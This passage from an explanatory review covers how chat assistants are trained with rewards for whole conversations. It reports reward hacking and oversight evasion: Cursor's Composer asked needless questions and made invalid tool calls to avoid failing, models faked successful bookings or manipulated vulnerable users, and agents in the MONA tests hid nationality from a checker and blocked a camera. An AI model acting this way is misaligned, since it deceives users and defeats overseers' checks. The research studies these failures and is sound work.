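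The same Gemini model wrote the training pairs and judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. The researchers also didn't train an assistant with the new reward model. The reward model learned from whole conversations but chose each reply without seeing the turns that followed, so its choices are still forecasts, though they may be better than an ordinary reward model's.

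### Estimating what a question is worth

A question can come before a good outcome without having caused it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about them but can't affect the choice, while asking whether they have to arrive by a certain time can affect it.

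CLEAT measures a question's worth as the difference between two averages:

value of a question = average result if the assistant asks it − average result if the assistant carries on

In the worked example with two possible readings, this is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. The average for carrying on includes cases where the assistant later asks questions by itself, so a question gets no credit for information the assistant would have obtained anyway. Both averages also depend on the assistant's abilities, so a question has no value if the assistant ignores the answer, a common weakness in the small models that Su and Healey tested.

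To estimate a question's value, the researchers run several continuations from the same point in a conversation with the same simulated user. Normally, the assistant carries on in two of them, two begin with a promising question, and one begins with a different question. They use the results to train both the assistant and a small extra model, called a controller, that learns to predict a question's value from the conversation so far. When the assistant is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, it leaves the rest of the conversation to the assistant.

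As the assistant learns, it gets better both at using answers and at managing without them, so the value of a question changes. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the controller during training. When they stopped updating it, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points on the six test settings they compared. Choosing training questions by how much they reveal about the user, instead of by their value, also lowered all six scores.

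With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten settings in the main comparison. On simulated travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 42.3% for ordinary training on final results. On IN3, which tests whether an assistant asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, it scored 84.0% against 77.5%. Some other gains, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecoms tasks, were within the variation between runs. CLEAT also scored higher than CollabLLM on all six measures in a separate comparison that included IN3. This suggests that comparing asking a question with carrying on may avoid some of the unnecessary questions that CollabLLM learned to ask.

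In a test of requests with missing information, the assistant still resolved every missing point before answering in only 34.9% of cases, although 48.4% of its final answers were correct. It also chose what to ask about from a prepared list, which made the task easier than it would be in open conversation.

REVOIR, the planning system from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes a similar comparison without training the assistant. Before each reply, it simulates the user's answers and subtracts a penalty for asking. In the experiment on ambiguous factual questions, a message had no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rose steadily to 1 at twice that length. A developer can therefore make the assistant ask less by lowering the word limits, whereas CLEAT would need retraining if its reward changed. But REVOIR has to repeat the simulations for every reply. It also simulates only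 one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another.

### What is known about deployed assistants

CLEAT and CollabLLM both need to restart a conversation from the same point, which is easy with a simulator and nearly impossible with a real person. However, companies that run popular assistants have large numbers of real follow-up messages and ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite one example of training on such data, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), in which Han and colleagues used the reactions of users of a live product. Han and colleagues also reported reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers want, when training optimized the reward too strongly.

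OpenAI has also trained a deployed model on users' reactions. Its April 2025 GPT-4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but each of these rates a single reply. OpenAI later promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would be closer to a conversation-level reward.

Researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Ant International helped develop CollabLLM, MUSIC, ITPO and FACA, so these companies know the techniques well. But the researchers trained open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial assistants, so the experiments are not evidence that the companies train their own products this way.

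## How rewards for whole conversations go wrong

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions with the current version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns these interactions into rewards, adjusts the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to users' code. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. It made edits less and less often until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

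### How a question became a way to avoid failure

Jackson and colleagues attribute the problem to "a particular quirk in our reward function". An example with invented numbers shows how such a quirk could work. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a reply without an edit scores 0.

1. A user asks for a difficult change that Composer has a 40% chance of getting right. Making the edit is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average.
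2. Asking a question is worth 0, so training makes questions more likely on tasks like this.
3. If the user's answer raises the chance of success to 70%, the edit is worth 0.4. Composer makes it, and the question was useful.
4. If the answer raises the chance only to 45%, the edit is still worth −0.1. Another question is worth 0, so Composer asks again, and the same comparison repeats after every answer.

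In the earlier example with two possible readings, each question lowered the score by 0.1, so answering at once was sometimes better. With the same penalty here, asking three questions and making no edit would score −0.3 over the whole conversation, and trying the edit immediately would be better.

Most of the judges in earlier experiments gave questions too little credit, whereas Composer's reward did not penalize them. A developer who responded to the usual bias against questions by adding points for them could easily end up with Cursor's problem. Some of Composer's extra questions may have been useful, since Cursor does want it to clarify ambiguous requests, but the model had a reason to ask questions even when they weren't useful.

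Composer also exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, the commands a model issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done soon object. That is plausible for code, where a user can see that no edit has appeared. The argument is less reassuring for personal advice, since OpenAI found that users' thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic.

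### Measuring too many questions as well as too few

A useful test has to penalise both unnecessary questions and wrong guesses. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce RegretBench, which scores whole conversations about ambiguous requests. One asks who the main actors are in the film *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. The model can ask a simulated user up to five questions in its own words before it answers. Its score is

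reward = success − cost − penalties

The success score is 1 if the model settles on the meaning the user intended and 0 otherwise. A length penalty rises with the number of tokens the assistant writes. Other penalties apply when the model asks a question that doesn't help separate the possible meanings, keeps asking after the meaning is clear, or reaches the limit without answering. They also apply when the user's reply is vague, contradictory or off topic.

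Ta and colleagues then compare each model with a reference strategy that plans its questions using the benchmark's own list of meanings. Regret is the reward a model loses relative to that strategy. To allow for how much a question could help in each case, they divide it by the most that asking could gain:

normalised regret = (reference reward − model's reward) ÷ (reference reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

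A score of 0 means the model did as well as the reference strategy, and 1 means it did no better than if it had answered at once. A score above 1 means it would have done better not to ask.

| Model | Success rate | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
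| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 succeeded equally often, but Llama asked almost one more question per conversation, and deductions cancelled nearly everything it gained by asking. K2-Think V2 succeeded slightly more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash but had by far the lowest reward. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and found the right meaning only 39.1% of the time.

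K2-Think's score reflects the length of its text more than its questions, because its penalty per question was about eleven times Llama 4 Scout's. The penalty counts only the assistant's text, so a long-winded model loses heavily even if the user has little to do, while a short question that takes the user ten minutes to answer is barely penalized. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that other uses may need different trade-offs, and that an extra confirmation may be worth having when the stakes are high.

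Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant meaning from RegretBench, so the benchmark can't show whether a model asks unnecessary questions when a request is already clear, which is where CollabLLM got worse. A developer would need to add clear requests to test for this.

In a separate test on product searches, Llama 4 Maverick did best of three models, with a normalised regret of 0.99. It asked an average of 2.4 questions per conversation but did no better than if it had recommended a product immediately.

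How models rank also depends on the simulated user who answers their questions. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick earned almost the same reward (0.57 and 0.56). With a user who sometimes contradicted themselves, Qwen's reward fell to 0.40 and Llama's only to 0.49. A developer who tested only with cooperative users would miss Llama's advantage.

### How simulated users differ from people

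Most simulated users are cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. First 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the 31 models.

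| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real customer would write only that they need help with a return. Real people also complained when things went wrong, while simulated customers tended to politely try another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

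Simulators also rated the agent too highly afterwards. GPT-5.1 overstated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. A conversation-level reward based on a simulated user's satisfaction would include this bias.

Checking the result with a program has its own problems. τ-bench's program compares the final state of the database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Either can be wrong, because a customer may not notice a wrong booking and the program can reject a valid solution that its designers didn't expect. Other researchers have also found errors in some of the tasks.

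The people in this study were role-playing, and their instructions told them what the customer wanted. Someone who is really planning a week in Portugal may not know whether they want beaches or cities until they see a plan. Neither the simulators nor the participants had to work out their goal, so the study probably understates how much simulated users differ from real ones.

The gap also varies between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the poorest match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Testing with simulators underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage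 points. For coding and writing, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and all 24 simulators taken together. In tutoring, real students skip hints that simulated students would follow.

These errors could teach an assistant to ask too few questions or too many. If simulated users give every detail at the start, the assistant has little to gain from asking and learns to answer immediately. If they hold details back but answer every question patiently, asking seems to have almost no downside. In the worked example, guessing became the better choice when just one in five users gave up after being asked a question.

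### Training with an unrealistic user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in the same way but with different simulators. One simulator was a larger Qwen model that was only told to play a user. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two AI judges, given the user's goal, scored each finished conversation. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for each pairing of assistant and simulator.

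| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user. To find out which was better with people, Suh and colleagues had 283 participants write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, so the 20-point gain against the role-playing user made no detectable difference to people. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the other trained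 assistant 57.3% of the time.

Replacing the role-playing simulator with a newer and larger model brought no significant improvement on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68.4% to 75.0%. Giving the role-playing users varied personality traits, such as impatience, also helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator.

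The human study also has a weakness, because participants chose between single replies and did not rate the finished text. One person preferred a reply partly for its "bolded headlines", so some of the advantage may come from the same surface features that influence other judges. CollabLLM trained with a role-playing simulator and still did better than ordinary Llama in its own study with people. The two results don't contradict each other, because CollabLLM used a different assistant, a different reward and ratings of whole conversations. Training with a role-playing simulator can produce a better assistant, but a high score with that simulator is poor evidence that the assistant has improved.

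Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't guarantee a realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues rated simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator, an ordinary chat model, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, a small model trained on real users' messages, scored 62.0. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), the paper that introduced UserLM-8B, reports that assistants perform worse with it and attributes this to its greater realism. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues instead suspect that small specialised models struggle to follow the detailed instructions for their role, which would make the simulated user harder to help without making it more like a person.

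### When the reward is the user's approval

Real users make the conversations realistic, but they also give the assistant another way to earn reward. The assistant can gain only by changing how a reply looks if a judge grades that reply alone, but if the reward is the user's approval at the end of a conversation, it can also gain by changing what the user believes, wants or expects. For example, an assistant that can't find a traveller a good hotel in Lisbon might win approval by persuading them that they didn't want to go there.

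Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn such behaviour. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

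The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The steering is harder to detect because it looks like a reasonable question, and a judge that gave credit for questions might reward it.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as using drugs. When the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was easily led, but the result also held without explicit hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model because they contained few prompts that would trigger the behaviour. Adding general safety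 data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training examples.

These experiments show what training can produce when feedback rewards harm, but not how often real feedback does so, because the researchers instructed some simulated users to approve of harmful replies. The GPT-4o update and the real users' ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed make it more plausible that some real users approve of such replies, but neither shows a deployed model learning to pick out vulnerable people.

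The effect of training on longer conversations is also uncertain. The therapy conversations, and another set about politics, had only one reply, so a model can learn manipulation without several turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. They predict, reasonably, that manipulation will become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve.

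### Rewarding one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose removing the incentive to plan such influence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The model learns only from the reward for its current step, and that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

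MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer has to approve the step without seeing what it leads to. A booking assistant would then get no reward for a user's later change of mind. It would be rewarded for discouraging the trip only if the overseer approved of that reply when it was written.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three tests where a model could earn more by cheating over several steps.

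| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote very easy tests that bad code could pass | Earned less reward but wrote better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

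In the loan test, nationality always predicted the correct decision by design, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It then approved or rejected the loan based on the tone of its own summary. A second model that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise.

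The programming and loan tests used an older Gemini model and had only two steps, while the camera test was a small grid game. The researchers designed all three so that cheating would earn more reward. None included a user who could answer a question or change their mind. The tests therefore show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat over several steps, but not how it would affect a chat assistant.

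The method also stops working if approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made the decision after each summary, and approval depended on the quality of that decision. The summaries began to hide nationality again, because the model could gain by influencing the copy. CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward is similar in that it scores a reply by simulating what follows. A model trained this way could gain by influencing the simulated user, though Wu and colleagues did not report such a case.

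Farquhar and colleagues raise the same objection to Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings. But they also concede that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. Hindsight ratings address that weakness. An assistant that gives personal advice could need protection from both problems.

### What MONA gives up

A model trained with MONA learns only strategies that the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a 2016 move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The researchers consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and would try better monitoring first, but they recommend studying it now for future systems whose plans people may not be able to evaluate. *An Approach to Technical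 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later Google DeepMind paper, also notes the loss in performance and warns that a highly capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

MONA can fail to teach even ordinary moves, such as asking a clarifying question. An overseer who considers only whether the reply already contains a correct answer would prefer a guess to a question, and MONA would train the assistant to guess. If the overseer's forecasts were accurate, approval would rank replies in the same order as optimal advantage, and training one step at a time would work well. MONA therefore depends on forecasting skill that ordinary per-turn judges often lack.

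Training on outcomes can reinforce a helpful question even if no judge predicted that it would help, but it can also reinforce a trick that raises the reward. Whether it is better than training on an overseer's approval depends on whether the final measure or the overseer's forecast is harder to game. For code, a developer can write tests that the assistant can't change, which makes outcomes a good guide. After a long conversation about a user's marriage, the final measure may be the user's opinion, which the assistant has spent an hour influencing. An overseer's approval is more attractive in that case, provided the overseer is harder to sway than the user.

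As a middle option, developers can count rewards for a limited number of later steps. In the camera test, counting somewhat more steps helped when the overseer's forecasts were inaccurate, but counting too many led the model to block the camera. CollabLLM looks only two turns ahead, which should also limit long-range influence.

Another compromise is to train a model to act as the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the camera test with a learned overseer that estimated how likely each action was to be part of good behaviour or of cheating. In data from the original experiments, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the model also never cheated, but it completed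 the task only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the model may have had too little practice to learn the task well or to discover how to cheat.
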